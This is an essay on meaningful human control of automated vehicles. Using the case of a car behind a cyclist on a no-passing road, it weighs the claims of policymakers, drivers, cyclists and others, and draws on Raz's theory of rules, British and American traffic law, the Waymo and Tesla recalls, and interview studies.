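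Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, cite research in which people needed 2 to 26 seconds to take over from an automated vehicle. At 30 km/h, the car travels about 17 metres in 2 seconds and more than 200 metres in 26. A commuter who took that long could hardly correct a pass that was too close. In a focus group that Santoni de Sio's colleagues held with 11 Dutch driving examiners, some doubted that drivers could learn to supervise such systems at all and thought that drivers should not be held responsible for now.

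The law can remove the unfairness either by giving the driver real influence or by no longer holding him answerable. Only the first gives him a claim on how the car behaves, and that claim is limited to being able to intervene. A claim to reach his meeting on time has to rest on the argument from use, which is also the only argument open to a passenger who cannot drive the car.

### Exposure to the danger

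The cyclist did not make the rules and is not using the car. Her claim comes from what the car could do to her:

1. A car near a cyclist exposes her to some risk of serious injury.
2. People who expose someone to such a risk for their own purposes must take her safety into account and be able to justify the risk to her.
3. The cyclist has not given up this protection by riding on the road.

The risk depends on the manoeuvre, and a car thirty metres behind her adds very little. The premise about justification is more modest than a right not to be put at risk of injury, which one could argue follows from the right not to be injured. Every car journey puts somebody at some risk, so an unlimited right of that kind would end driving, and probably cycling too, because cyclists sometimes hit pedestrians. The more modest duty avoids this result, but it leaves open how much risk the commuter's five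 minutes can justify.

The last premise can still hold if the cyclist chose a road without a cycle path. She may have accepted the danger of ordinary traffic, but unlike the car's owner, she did not choose the software driving the car behind her. She may also have no other way to get to work.

The argument from exposure applies to more people than the models usually include, since the oncoming driver and everyone inside the car are exposed too. Giving the cyclist extra weight because she has no vehicle body around her therefore needs a separate argument. Exposure also doesn't justify everything the models count in her favour. Suryana and colleagues count her comfort as well as her safety, and lower her score when the car follows closely for too long. Some of that discomfort is fear of a real danger, which exposure explains, but if she merely finds the car irritating, her complaint needs a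 different justification.

### Is the cyclist one of the car's controllers?

It is odd to say that a cyclist controls a vehicle because the vehicle tracks the cyclist's reasons, but the phrase "meaningful human control" suggests this. Pedestrians walking under a crane do not control it, even though the operator has to keep the load away from them and a good operator responds to their safety at every moment.

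Veluwenkamp reserves the term for control that makes a person morally responsible for what the system does, and the cyclist has no such control. The car will brake if she wobbles, but a deer can also make it brake, so this influence doesn't make her responsible for the car's behaviour.

Members of the Delft group have nevertheless tried to treat pedestrians and cyclists as controllers, in a proposal for streets where automated cars mix with other road users. In their example of a zebra crossing, they arrange the people involved in four levels, with the road authority at the top, then the vehicle's designers, then its driver or passengers, and pedestrians and cyclists at the bottom. Their rule, a version of the illustrative one for the proximity scale, is that the traffic system responds to the lowest level whose reasons do not conflict with those of any level above.

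Cars stop for a pedestrian who crosses lawfully because she is at the lowest level, which has priority, and her reasons are in harmony with the rest. If a driver refuses to stop, his car overrides him. If a pedestrian stands on the crossing just to hold up traffic, she loses her priority, and the people in the cars may choose what to do, such as sounding the horn or steering carefully round her. The cars still may not hurt her, because the road authority's concern for safety still applies. Pedestrians and cyclists are about as close as drivers to what the vehicle does, so the proposal's decision to place them below drivers is a deliberate moral choice to favour them.

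On the no-passing road, the car still stays behind the bicycle, even if the cyclist would rather it passed with plenty of room. Her wish conflicts with the solid lines, so priority moves up to the commuter. The commuter also wants to pass, so priority moves up again to the designers, who presumably respect the law.

A more serious difficulty is the tracing condition, which requires controllers to understand the system and their own responsibility for it. The Delft proposal acknowledges this difficulty and leaves the question of how suitable a pedestrian is for a major role in the chain of control partly to research. It suggests educating pedestrians and cyclists, and holds that designers should ensure the system never responds to the reasons of anyone who fails the tracing requirements. Taken literally, this last requirement means that a car should disregard the reasons of a six-year-old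 on a crossing.

Nobody intends that. A defender could point out that the road authority's concern for safety protects the child, as it protects the pedestrian who blocks traffic. That is a good answer, but it means the child is safe because the people in control owe her consideration, whether or not she is one of them. The same must then be true of an adult on a bicycle. Cars should have to give her space even if she knows nothing about driving software.

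Santoni de Sio and colleagues allow for this view when they say that the people who satisfy the tracing condition need not be the people whose reasons the system tracks. But in the same paper they define tracking as a match between the vehicle's behaviour and the reasons of its human *controllers*, which would leave out the cyclist. The simplest correction is to say that a car under proper human control responds to the cyclist's reasons, while designers, drivers and public authorities control it.

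The wording matters in practice. Suppose a company programs its cars to leave a metre and a half when passing cyclists, and announces that cyclists now share control of the fleet. The cyclists could not stop the company from cutting the distance to a metre in the next update, and might not learn of the change until a car passed them. They would have something closer to control if they could vote for the people who set the minimum distance, sit on the body that reviews it, or make complaints that forced the company to change the software.

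### People the three-party list leaves out

Designers and manufacturers are the most influential groups missing from the list. Calvert and colleagues treat vehicle designers and governments as important stakeholders because they can change how the whole system works. SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, adds designers and policymakers to its version of the proximity scale. In its example, an update makes a vehicle extra cautious, with a low top speed and more distance from other vehicles.

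Influence does not give someone a claim, however. If a company wants its cars to pass quickly because fast journeys sell, that preference should have no weight of its own against the cyclist, though the passengers' time may have some. Engineers have knowledge that everyone else's claims depend on, such as how far the sensors can detect objects at dusk, and they may refuse to release a manoeuvre they cannot make safe. In the expert interviews by Suryana and colleagues, one participant said designers must build in safe fallbacks instead of relying on the user's attention, which treats designers mainly as people with duties.

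A remote operator, who watches over vehicles from a control centre, may be responsible for a car without being in or near it. Calvert and colleagues include the employee of a back-up control centre among those who could satisfy the tracing condition. Like the driver's, her claim can rest on responsibility. She needs enough information and time to act, and without them she should not take the blame.

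Evidence from other industries suggests that employers can easily neglect this. Calvert and colleagues cite studies from 2013 and 2014 in which unmanned aircraft had about 100 times the accident rate of piloted general aircraft, mainly because of badly designed controls and interfaces. Ship's officers who supervise automatic positioning systems described the work to researchers as "99% boredom and 1% panic".

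The bicycle causes most of the delay for motorists queuing behind the automated car, though they seem to have the same complaint as the commuter. Automation adds to the delay only for drivers who would otherwise have crossed the solid lines to pass, which the law did not entitle them to do. Such a driver may also try to pass the car and the bicycle together, which keeps him on the wrong side of the road for longer. The queue on this road therefore matters more as a source of danger than as a group with a claim to go faster.

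When an automated car could legally pass but hangs back out of excessive caution, the motorists behind it have a fair complaint. One of the interviewed experts warned that needless stops and yielding frustrate other drivers. Their claim rests on their right to use the road. Authority, use, responsibility and exposure do not explain it, because these drivers did not make the rules, are neither using the automated car nor responsible for it, and may be in no danger from it.

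The cyclist has that right too. Suryana and colleagues describe her as commuting, but their models score only her safety and comfort, not her progress. If progress counts for the commuter, it must count for her, and she has a claim not to have to pull over whenever a faster vehicle arrives.

Residents mostly hold weaker claims, about noise, exhaust and traffic past their doors, which usually affect the vehicle through the local council's rules. A resident backing out of her drive, however, is directly exposed to the car. Police officers belong with the policymakers, but they can also direct a car in person. If an officer at an accident waves a car across the solid lines, the car should go. A planner that represents the policymaker only by the car's distance from the centre line would score obeying the officer as a violation.

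People who cannot afford automated vehicles have a claim about the transport system as a whole, but it rarely affects a single manoeuvre. One expert told Suryana and colleagues that lanes reserved for such vehicles could exclude these people from part of the road. Another thought that safety features should not be sold as an extra. A third wanted cars to give people equal consideration whatever their wealth, which would rule out a paid "hurry" setting that passed bicycles more closely. A fourth thought the duty to avoid harm should also cover animals. In a theory where vehicles should track *human* reasons, animals count only through the people who care about them.

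### Should everyone affected have a say?

Political philosophers discuss the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. This single principle would replace all these grounds. It would give the cyclist, the oncoming driver and the residents a claim without separate arguments, and it would explain why a company should not decide the passing distance alone.

The usual objection to giving a say to everyone affected is that this includes nearly everyone. A software setting affects every cyclist the fleet will meet, everyone who breathes the exhaust, and people in other cities where the company expands next year. The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that who is affected also depends on which option is chosen. A strict version of the principle therefore has to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to giving everybody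 a vote on everything.

Defenders can reply that people should have a say in proportion to what they have at stake. A cyclist whose life is at risk would then have far more say than someone two streets away who breathes the exhaust. This removes the absurdity, but someone has to measure the stakes, and whoever does so gains a good deal of power.

Having a say is also different from receiving consideration. A car has only a second or two to choose a path and cannot consult anyone, so the people near it can only receive consideration. People can have a say in the slower process that sets the rules and the passing distance, where including many people does little harm. Even those who will never meet a particular car can reasonably take part in a public consultation about how all such cars treat cyclists.

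Management research has a narrower test. In 1997, Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed that managers pay attention to stakeholders according to three attributes: their power over the firm, the legitimacy of their relationship with it, and the urgency of their claim. For a carmaker, the regulator and the customer both have power and legitimacy, and the customer's claim also becomes urgent when he is late. The cyclist has a legitimate claim, and an extremely urgent one if the car is about to pass her, but she has almost no power over the company. Mitchell, Agle and Wood call such stakeholders "dependent" because they need someone more powerful to press their case.

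This is a useful prediction of whom a company will neglect, but it would be a bad guide to whom a vehicle *should* respond to, because a cyclist does not deserve less room for being unable to hurt the company's sales. Without power, the test consists of urgency and legitimacy. Urgency helps in ranking claims, but legitimacy is what the arguments from authority, use, responsibility and exposure are meant to establish.

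### Roles and the people who fill them

Drivers, cyclists and policymakers are overlapping groups. A commuter who drives to work may also cycle at weekends, walk his children to school and vote for the council that paints the lines. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, proposes a method for policy decisions about risk that begins by sorting the people concerned into those exposed to the risk, those who benefit and those who decide. He calls these "distinct but compatible roles", so one person can have several. The next step is to look for ethically problematic combinations of roles.

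Hansson's roles correspond closely to the cyclist, the driver and the policymaker, but they also give reason to be wary of a company that sets the passing distance and earns money from faster journeys. Such a company both decides and benefits, while the cyclist bears the risk. The commuter who presses a "hurry" button is in a similar position, although he shares some of the danger if the car meets oncoming traffic.

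The gains and losses from a driving rule may roughly even out for people who change roles. If cars pass cyclists closely, a commuter who drives on weekdays and cycles at the weekend gains in the car and loses on the bicycle. A child, or an adult who cannot afford a car, never drives and so has no such gain to offset the loss. The exchange of roles can support a rule among people who do change roles, but designers should not assume that it covers everybody on the road.

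Policymakers, drivers and vulnerable road users are a reasonable starting point for the overtaking case because these roles bring in the public rule, the purpose of the journey and the person the car is most likely to injure. But they don't cover everyone whose reasons should count. The oncoming driver should be considered separately, the cyclist's progress should count as well as her safety, and a remote operator, where there is one, must be able to supervise the vehicle in practice. Each addition gives designers another weight to choose. The manufacturer often chooses these weights. It doesn't need one for its own interests, but people outside the company need to be able to check the weights it sets.

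## What policymakers' rules demand, and when they may give way

People who disagree about whether a car may cross a double line are often talking about different things: the rule, its purpose or the authority behind it. The rule is the instruction not to cross. Its purpose is usually to prevent head-on collisions where drivers cannot see far enough ahead to pass safely. The authority is a public body's right to decide the matter for all road users.

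A road rule can lack a purpose or proper authority. If a road crew paints a no-overtaking line on the wrong stretch by mistake, the rule has proper authority but no purpose. If a shopkeeper paints one outside his shop, it may well prevent accidents, but he had no right to make the rule. A planner that represents the policymaker with a score for how well the car keeps to its own side captures only the rule, not its authority or purpose.

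### Rules that replace weighing

Joseph Raz held that rules are reasons of a particular kind. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he describes two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator, who considers the reasons on both sides and decides. If the loser then treats her decision as one more reason to weigh alongside those he gave her, he misses the point of going to her. Her decision already takes his reasons into account, so he would be counting them twice.

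Raz called such a decision a pre-emptive reason, because it replaces some of the reasons people would otherwise weigh. He thought the instructions of a legitimate authority work the same way. A legislature that bans crossing a solid line presumably knows that drivers lose time behind tractors and bicycles, and has decided that lost time does not justify the danger. Engineers who weigh the commuter's delay against the ban are reconsidering what the legislature has already decided.

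However, the ban replaces only the reasons that the legislature considered or meant drivers to leave to it. Those probably don't include the need to avoid a child who has just fallen off her bicycle in front of the car, so a driver who swerves across the line to miss her is not overruling anything the legislature decided.

Raz's account suggests that the designers of the invented planner described earlier could make it ignore delay whenever a trajectory crosses a solid line, but still count the penalty for a collision. In the choice between following the cyclist and passing wide, only the lane-crossing penalties of 0 and 8 would then count, so the car would stay behind the cyclist however late the commuter is. It would still swerve across the line to avoid the child. If the designers instead added up all the penalties, the car would cross once the delay was long enough, whatever weight they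 put on the line. If they discarded every trajectory that crosses the line, the car would stay in its lane even when that meant hitting the child.

Many philosophers doubt that rules work like this. A driver taking a badly injured friend to hospital also wants to save time, and few people would blame him for crossing the line to pass a bicycle if he could see that the road was clear. The simplest explanation is that his need outweighs the rule, even though the rule has great weight. A follower of Raz has to say that the legislature's decision about delay did not cover delays of that kind. This answer may be right, but it is rather convenient, since nobody knows exactly which delays the legislators had in mind.

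### Whether an empty lane cancels the rule

If the line is meant to prevent collisions and there is nothing to collide with, the rule can seem pointless. One expert in the Delft interviews, who works on AI ethics, thought human drivers would find it "stupid" for a car to stay behind the bicycle when the opposite lane was empty.

But the opposite lane has to be empty for some distance before it is safe to use. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 km/h and a bicycle at 15. To pull out, pass and pull in again with reasonable gaps, the car has to gain about 25 metres on the bicycle, which takes six seconds. In that time the car covers 50 metres, and an oncoming car at the same speed covers another 50. The driver needs to see about 100 metres of clear road before starting, and more if the oncoming driver is speeding. On a quiet road, the visible part of the opposite lane will be empty most of the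 time even where drivers can't see that far, so an empty lane is no evidence that the rule is wrong there.

Raz distinguishes between clear mistakes and great ones. If someone adds up a long column of whole numbers and gets a fraction, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps by very little. A whole-number total could be wrong by thousands without anyone noticing until they redo the sum. People can therefore refuse to follow an authority's clear mistakes without rechecking all of its reasoning. If a fallen tree blocks the lane, anyone can see that the ban on crossing the line was not meant to close the road. But if the obstacle is a bicycle travelling at 15 km/h and the car has 120 metres of clear view, someone has to redo the traffic engineer's calculation to find out whether the ban is mistaken.

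Raz held that an authority is normally legitimate over people when following its instructions, rather than their own judgement, helps them act better on the reasons that already apply to them. Human drivers judge the speed of oncoming cars poorly, so they do better to obey the line. An automated car that measures distance and speed directly may not need the line for that purpose.

This weakens one ground for the ban but leaves others. An oncoming driver rounds the bend trusting that nobody is in her lane, and she cannot know that the car she meets has measured the gap. The rule is also meant to bind the company that considers its cars good enough to ignore the line, and that company has a commercial interest in reaching that conclusion.

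### For and against strict compliance

Much of the case for strict compliance is that it makes automated vehicles more predictable to other people. Cyclists, pedestrians and oncoming drivers plan their movements on the assumption that most traffic keeps to the rules, and they have less experience of driverless cars than of human drivers. Strict compliance also leaves decisions about acceptable danger with bodies that voters can influence. It is also easier to check, because anyone with a camera can tell whether a car crossed a line. An inspector would need the company's sensor records and its definition of "safe" to tell whether the car crossed only when it was safe to do so.

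The case is stronger because software can repeat the same error many times. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's driverless cars had illegally passed school buses stopped for children about twenty times. Several of these incidents happened after Waymo had changed its software to prevent them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, investigated, and Waymo recalled the software in December. As far as anyone knows, nobody at Waymo had decided that its cars should pass school buses. If an unintended fault can cause about twenty violations in one city, a deliberate exception with a slightly wrong threshold could cause far more.

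However, every general rule covers some cases in which it does no good. The line still applies at four in the morning, and to a driver who can see half a kilometre over a hedge. Strict compliance can even add danger. An American safety consultant in the Delft interviews argued that a car may be safer matching the speed of the traffic around it than keeping strictly to the limit.

Legislators also write traffic rules knowing that the police will overlook many harmless breaches. A human driver who puts one wheel over the line to give a cyclist more room is very unlikely to be prosecuted. An automated vehicle that never does this follows a stricter standard than the one applied to human drivers, and legislators probably never voted for that standard.

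The argument for exceptions is strongest when two rules conflict, since a car then has to break one of them. In the cyclist case, however, a car that stays well behind the bicycle leaves her enough room and does not cross the line, so it probably breaks no rule. Anyone who wants the car to pass has to argue that obeying the law is too burdensome here, and say who is entitled to decide that.

### Exceptions that lawmakers have written themselves

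In some places, lawmakers have already decided when a driver may cross a solid line. British roads have double white lines instead of yellow ones, and the Highway Code, the official guide to the rules of the road, lets a driver cross a solid one if it is necessary and the road is clear, either to pass a stationary vehicle or to overtake a bicycle, a horse or a road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less. One British safety consultant in the Delft study knew this rule and expected the car to pass for that reason, so the researchers counted legal compliance as one of the reasons *for* overtaking.

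The exception is narrow, because many people who cycle to work ride faster than 10 mph and the car would have to stay behind them. It easily covers the cyclist in the Delft group's simulation, who rides at 5 km/h. The cyclist in the interviews moves at half the car's speed, so a British driver could pass her only if the car had been travelling at 20 mph or less.

Ohio's legislature instead lets a driver pass in a no-passing zone if the slower vehicle is moving at less than half the speed limit, the driver can pass without speeding, and the driver can see far enough ahead. The simulated cyclist qualifies under this rule too. The cyclist in the interviews, who was moving at exactly half the car's speed, would narrowly fail to qualify if the car had been driving at the limit.

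Engineers can program conditions like these directly, because they concern speeds and distances that the car already measures. "Necessary" and "clear" still need interpretation, but a company that interprets them is applying a public rule, and other people can object to its reading. An oncoming driver can also know about the exception, which she could not if a manufacturer had adopted it privately.

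Tesla made its own exception to the stop-sign rule when it added a "rolling stop" function to its Full Self-Driving Beta software. The function let a car pass an all-way stop without stopping completely, as many human drivers do. Tesla had set conditions that a careful driver might choose: a speed below 5.6 mph, good visibility, roads with low speed limits, and no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby. After meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla agreed to disable the function and recalled nearly 54,000 cars through a software update. The company said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function.

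NHTSA held that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash. It did not need to show that Tesla had chosen its conditions badly. A legislature could still have allowed the practice, as Idaho's did in 1982 when it let cyclists treat a stop sign as a give-way sign. Both the British rule and Tesla's function made an exception for apparently harmless cases, but only the British exception came from people with the authority to make it.

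### Britain's new law and California's notices

Britain has a detailed law for automated vehicles, but in mid-2026 its central provisions were not yet in force. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) allows the transport secretary to authorise a vehicle for automated use only if it can travel "safely and legally" with nobody watching the road. To meet the legal part of that test, a vehicle needs only "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction".

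The terms are harsher once a vehicle is on the road, because a single infraction lets the transport secretary vary, suspend or withdraw its authorisation without the company's agreement. The transport secretary does not have to use this power, so a company whose cars crossed a solid line to pass bicycles would depend on official leniency, much as a human driver does. However, the company could lose its whole fleet's authorisation instead of paying a fine.

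The British scheme allows some vehicles to hand over to a human driver, but the car must drive safely and legally until the person has taken control, and it must respond safely if the person never does. It cannot start to cross the line while it waits for someone to take responsibility.

The UK Parliament told the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles for the "safely" half of the test. The principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. When writing them, the transport secretary must consult organisations that represent businesses making or operating automated vehicles, the interests of road users, and the cause of road safety. That list doesn't mention cyclists or pedestrians separately, so on the wording alone, a motoring club might be enough to represent road users. Both Houses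 of Parliament must approve the first statement, but a revised one takes effect after 40 days unless either House objects, so ministers will find it easier to change the principles than to introduce them.

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a public consultation paper published on 17 June, sets out ten draft principles. The department describes a careful and competent driver as better than an average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. Not everyone finds this standard clear or demanding enough. When the previous government proposed it, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against, and members of the public who discussed it in workshops often found it ambiguous.

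The draft begins with the principle that self-driving vehicles should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, including road markings. It contains no general permission to break a rule when doing so would be safe or convenient. A car could still cross the line to pass a cyclist riding at 8 mph, because the Highway Code allows that, but the draft gives no similar permission for a cyclist riding at 12 mph. Other principles ask vehicles to be considerate around cyclists and to avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. These principles protect the cyclist from a close pass, but they don't obviously allow a car to cross the line for her comfort.

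Under another passage, companies that train software on data from human drivers, or compare their vehicles with human drivers, should use drivers who "follow traffic rules". Tesla therefore could not defend a rolling stop in Britain by showing that most people do it.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm CMS, which expects the full regime in the second half of 2027. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the transport technology industry association ITS UK supports the draft as a sensible foundation. The government does not appear to have published a final version by early December. The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle under the new scheme until a statement is in effect.

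National rules are also only part of what policymakers want. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services in the capital. The criteria include road danger, congestion, accessibility, passengers' safety and dealings with the emergency services. A car that holds up traffic by crawling behind a bicycle may do well on road danger but badly on congestion, so even a policymaker who doesn't care about the commuter can have reasons for and against the car staying behind the bicycle.

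In the United States, the immediate problem has been whom to penalise. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn and found no driver to ticket. Under a state law that applies from July 2026, officers can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which grants the permits it depends on. Like the British scheme, the Californian one directs enforcement at the company responsible for the software, and neither gives that company the right to decide which violations are reasonable.

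### Eighteen experts on the cyclist

The people who study and build these vehicles are more willing to allow exceptions to the rule, at least in a study that Suryana and colleagues released in July 2025. Suryana (2026) revised that study and added results missing from the earlier version in a doctoral dissertation at Delft, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*.

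The researchers invited 35 experts, first from their own professional networks and then through recommendations. Eighteen agreed to take part. Twelve worked in universities and six in industry. Seven were based in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in Britain and one in Israel. Their fields included motion planning, human factors, ethics, traffic psychology and law.

Each online interview was planned to last 45 to 60 minutes. The interviewer first asked open questions about what an automated vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre and which moral aspects matter. The experts then watched a video of the cyclist scenario, predicted what everyone in it would do and explained why. Finally, they ranked the wishes of the passenger, the cyclist and the policymaker by importance.

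The researchers split the answers to the opening questions into separate statements and looked for the normative reason, in Veluwenkamp's sense, behind each one. They grouped these reasons into thirteen categories and noted whose reasons each category reflected.

| Category | Example of what experts asked of the vehicle | People whose reasons it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Rule compliance | Obey signals and road signs | Policymakers, road users, designers |
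| Social appropriateness | Drive politely and never seem threatening | Road users, general public, local community |
| Environmental impact | Drive smoothly to save fuel | General public, designers |
| Fairness | Protect people equally, whatever their wealth | General public, road users, vulnerable road users, designers |
| Efficiency | Respect a passenger's wish to arrive sooner | People in the vehicle, designers, road users |
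| Acceptance | Drive in a way passengers find acceptable over time | People in the vehicle |
| Cultural adaptation | Give way as local people expect | Policymakers, local community, designers, road users |
| Safety | Leave extra room when something blocks the view | Vulnerable road users, road users, general public, designers |
| Interaction management | Predict what pedestrians will do and signal clearly | Road users, vulnerable road users, people in the vehicle, general public, designers |
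| Comfort | Avoid harsh braking | People in the vehicle, road users, designers |
| Continuous control | Monitor the surroundings all the time | Designers |
| Control transition | Warn the driver in good time before a handover | People in the vehicle, designers |
| Vigilance and readiness | Do not rely on the driver to stay alert | People in the vehicle, designers |

Policymakers appear in only two rows, rule compliance and cultural adaptation. Based on the experts' remarks, the researchers linked safety with road users, designers and the public instead. This fits the distinction between a rule and its purpose, since the danger that lawmakers' ban on crossing is meant to prevent matters to everybody.

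No new category appeared after the fourteenth interview, which suggests that more interviews with similar people would have added little. But the total of thirteen is less certain than it looks, because five of the categories, including environmental impact and acceptance, rest on the remarks of one expert each. The researchers also sorted the reasons into normative, strategic, tactical and operational levels. They checked their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Two coders reached 0.77 on which reasons were moral, but only 0.11 to 0.22 for the strategic level and 0 to 0.18 for the operational level. They settled the differences by discussion. The list is useful for noticing considerations one might have forgotten, but building software that depends on a reason's level would be risky.

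### What the car will do and what it should do

The experts who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly said that companies program such cars to obey the law, or that passing was dangerous. Suryana names six who expected an overtake. Five thought the human would take the wheel, and the sixth was the consultant who believed that passing was legal. By Suryana's account, then, none of the six expected the software to break the law by itself.

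Six experts thought the car *should* pass the cyclist, even across the double line. They argued that driving slowly behind the cyclist disrupts traffic, tires or annoys the driver, raises emissions and puts stress on the cyclist. Only one said the car should stay behind, because developers program cars to follow traffic rules today and should continue to. This expert was also the only participant who specialized in automated vehicle law.

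The interviewer asked for predictions, not for views on what the car ought to do, so the answers don't show a seventeen-to-one split on that question. Seven experts volunteered an opinion on it, and they divided six to one. It is unknown how the other eleven would have answered, but at least one might have sided with the lawyer. This expert refused to rank the three parties and argued that legal and safety obligations, not a trade-off between preferences, should determine the car's behaviour. The dissertation is also inconsistent about one of the six, a human-factors researcher whom it elsewhere describes as supporting strict rule-following on principle.

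The lawyer's lone position is still suggestive. Lawyers may be too attached to rules, or engineers and psychologists may underrate the purpose of rules, but one person's view isn't enough to tell which.

Suryana and colleagues concluded from the experts' explanations that the experts treated safety as non-negotiable. They valued obeying the rule when doing so served safety and the flow of traffic, but could accept breaking it otherwise. Efficiency and comfort mattered to them only if the manoeuvre was safe.

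The ranking, which appears only in the 2026 version, seems to support this. Of the 17 experts who answered, 12 put the cyclist first and five the policymaker. Ten put the passenger last. Those who favoured the cyclist mostly cited her vulnerability, while those who favoured the policymaker cited the rule of law and regulators' role as representatives of the public.

However, the wording of the question strongly influenced the experts' answers, since few people would publicly rank punctuality above someone's safety. The experts read that the passenger wanted to get to the office on time, the cyclist wanted a safe distance, and the policymaker wanted everyone to keep to their lanes for safety.

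Taken literally, the experts' ranking also implies that the car should wait rather than overtake. Staying thirty metres behind the bicycle gives the cyclist a safe distance and the policymaker compliance with the rules. It disappoints only the passenger, whom most of the experts ranked last. The six experts who wanted the car to pass must have been considering something the question left out, such as the cyclist's discomfort at being followed or the drivers queuing behind.

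Suryana derives three guidelines from the interviews. The safety of the most vulnerable comes before the interests of better-protected people. A car should obey the law by default, but may depart from it, within tight limits, if strict obedience would endanger vulnerable people or harm collective interests, provided the departure is fully safe. Any departure must serve the public good and not just the convenience of the people in the car.

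The last guideline resembles Raz's idea of a rule that excludes certain reasons. The commuter's meeting cannot count as a reason to cross the line, however important it is. But Raz left it to the authority to decide which reasons a rule replaces, and here that decision would fall to designers. They would also have to judge whether frustration in the queue concerns the public good or only the convenience of several people.

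The requirement of full safety is harder to meet than the experts' support for passing suggests. They had read that no safe passing zone was visible, which, taken literally, rules out overtaking. If they were picturing a long, straight, empty road, they were judging a different road from the one described, and the authority might never have painted the line there.

### What the panel cannot settle

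Eighteen professionals can supply reasons that a designer should consider, because a good argument does not need a large sample, but they cannot establish how other people feel or behave. The three who mentioned cyclists' stress may well be right, though they were not reporting measurements. To find out whether cyclists prefer a car that waits thirty metres back to one that passes with a metre and a half to spare, researchers would have to ask cyclists who have experienced both, and preferably observe how they ride.

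The same applies to the prediction that drivers will take over. One expert said they would personally do it, but researchers would need a driving simulator or records from real cars to find out how many commuters would, after how long, and how safely.

The panel says least about regulators. Its members came from universities and industry, and no serving official took part. For the interviews, the researchers described the policymaker in one sentence, with a single wish. Legislators and regulators have been making their own decisions about such cases, and have tended to be stricter than the six experts who wanted the car to pass.

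## What drivers and passengers may ask of the vehicle

Most of the experts in the Delft interviews ranked the passenger's punctuality last. Passengers also want to arrive uninjured and reasonably comfortable. They may want the car to recognise what they are trying to do, and to let them take the wheel when it gets something wrong. These wishes differ greatly in how much they burden other people.

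### What each wish costs other people

Safety is the commuter's strongest claim, since a head-on collision could kill him too. It easily outweighs other people's convenience, so the car may brake hard for a fallen branch even if the drivers behind have to brake as well. But it does not entitle him to shift his danger onto someone else. If a lorry drifts towards the car and the only room to swerve is where the cyclist is riding, her claim not to be injured is at least as good as his, and he brought a heavy vehicle to the road. When the car is behind the bicycle, his safety also conflicts with his punctuality, because waiting is probably safest for him.

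A commuter can reasonably expect the car to help him arrive on time when this places little burden on others. The car can take the quicker route, pull away promptly at a green light, and pass a cyclist where passing is legal and there is room. Beyond that, saving him time usually makes other people less safe. Over ten kilometres, driving at 60 km/h instead of 50 saves him two minutes but raises the car's energy in a collision by 44%, which increases the danger to a pedestrian he might hit, who gains nothing from the faster trip.

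A comfortable ride often requires little sacrifice from anyone. A car that slows down early for a bicycle is gentler on both its occupants and the cyclist, and loses only a second or two. But passengers have no reasonable complaint if the car brakes sharply to avoid hitting a child, even if they are holding hot coffee.

A driver who wants to be understood may want the car to work out what he intends, and may also want to know what the car is doing. If the screen showed that the car was waiting because of the solid lines, he might be less irritated, and other road users would be no worse off. The car need not act on the intentions it works out. For example, it could detect that he is late and still stay behind the bicycle.

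Drivers have a claim to take over because they are answerable for the car, but a driver who can correct the software can also overrule it when it is right. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reported such an override in July. Being entitled to intervene does not justify everything a driver then does.

### What Tesla users reported

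In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) examined how far real cars meet some of these claims. They analysed 99 of 103 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, both Level 2 systems, leaving out the four in German. The interviews took place over Zoom and lasted 78 minutes on average. Nordhoff had collected them for an earlier project, so nobody had asked the drivers directly about meaningful human control.

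For the tracking condition, the researchers looked at automatic emergency braking, collision warnings, blind-spot monitoring and lane keeping. They used a program to find passages in the transcripts where related words, such as "emergency" and "braking", occurred close together. They judged whether the feature in each passage met the manufacturer's expectations by checking whether it had behaved as Tesla's website describes. They judged whether it met the driver's expectations by checking whether the driver seemed to feel safe and trusting.

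Blind-spot monitoring and lane keeping met both sets of expectations in more than 80% of the passages about them. Emergency braking and collision warnings had a more mixed record. Drivers described cars that failed to react to debris on the motorway and cars that braked without cause, which Tesla owners call phantom braking. In one case, sunlight blinded a camera. Another car stayed in a lane that had become a turning lane and drove straight on.

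No driver felt good about a feature that had not worked as Tesla described, but some were also uneasy about features that worked. One driver's car kept to its lane but drove much too close to parked vehicles, which the driver found stressful. Cyclists make a similar complaint about cars that pass too close to them.

The same interviews give different results when the standard is what the driver wanted instead of what Tesla describes. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) had applied that standard to steering, braking and accelerating. In all 37 passages where drivers felt unsafe, the car had failed to do what they wanted. But of the 26 passages where drivers felt safe about the braking, seven described braking they had not wanted. Two drivers said they felt safe because they could quickly override the car. Their sense of safety came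 partly from confidence in themselves, so a high safety rating does not show that the software responds to a driver's reasons.

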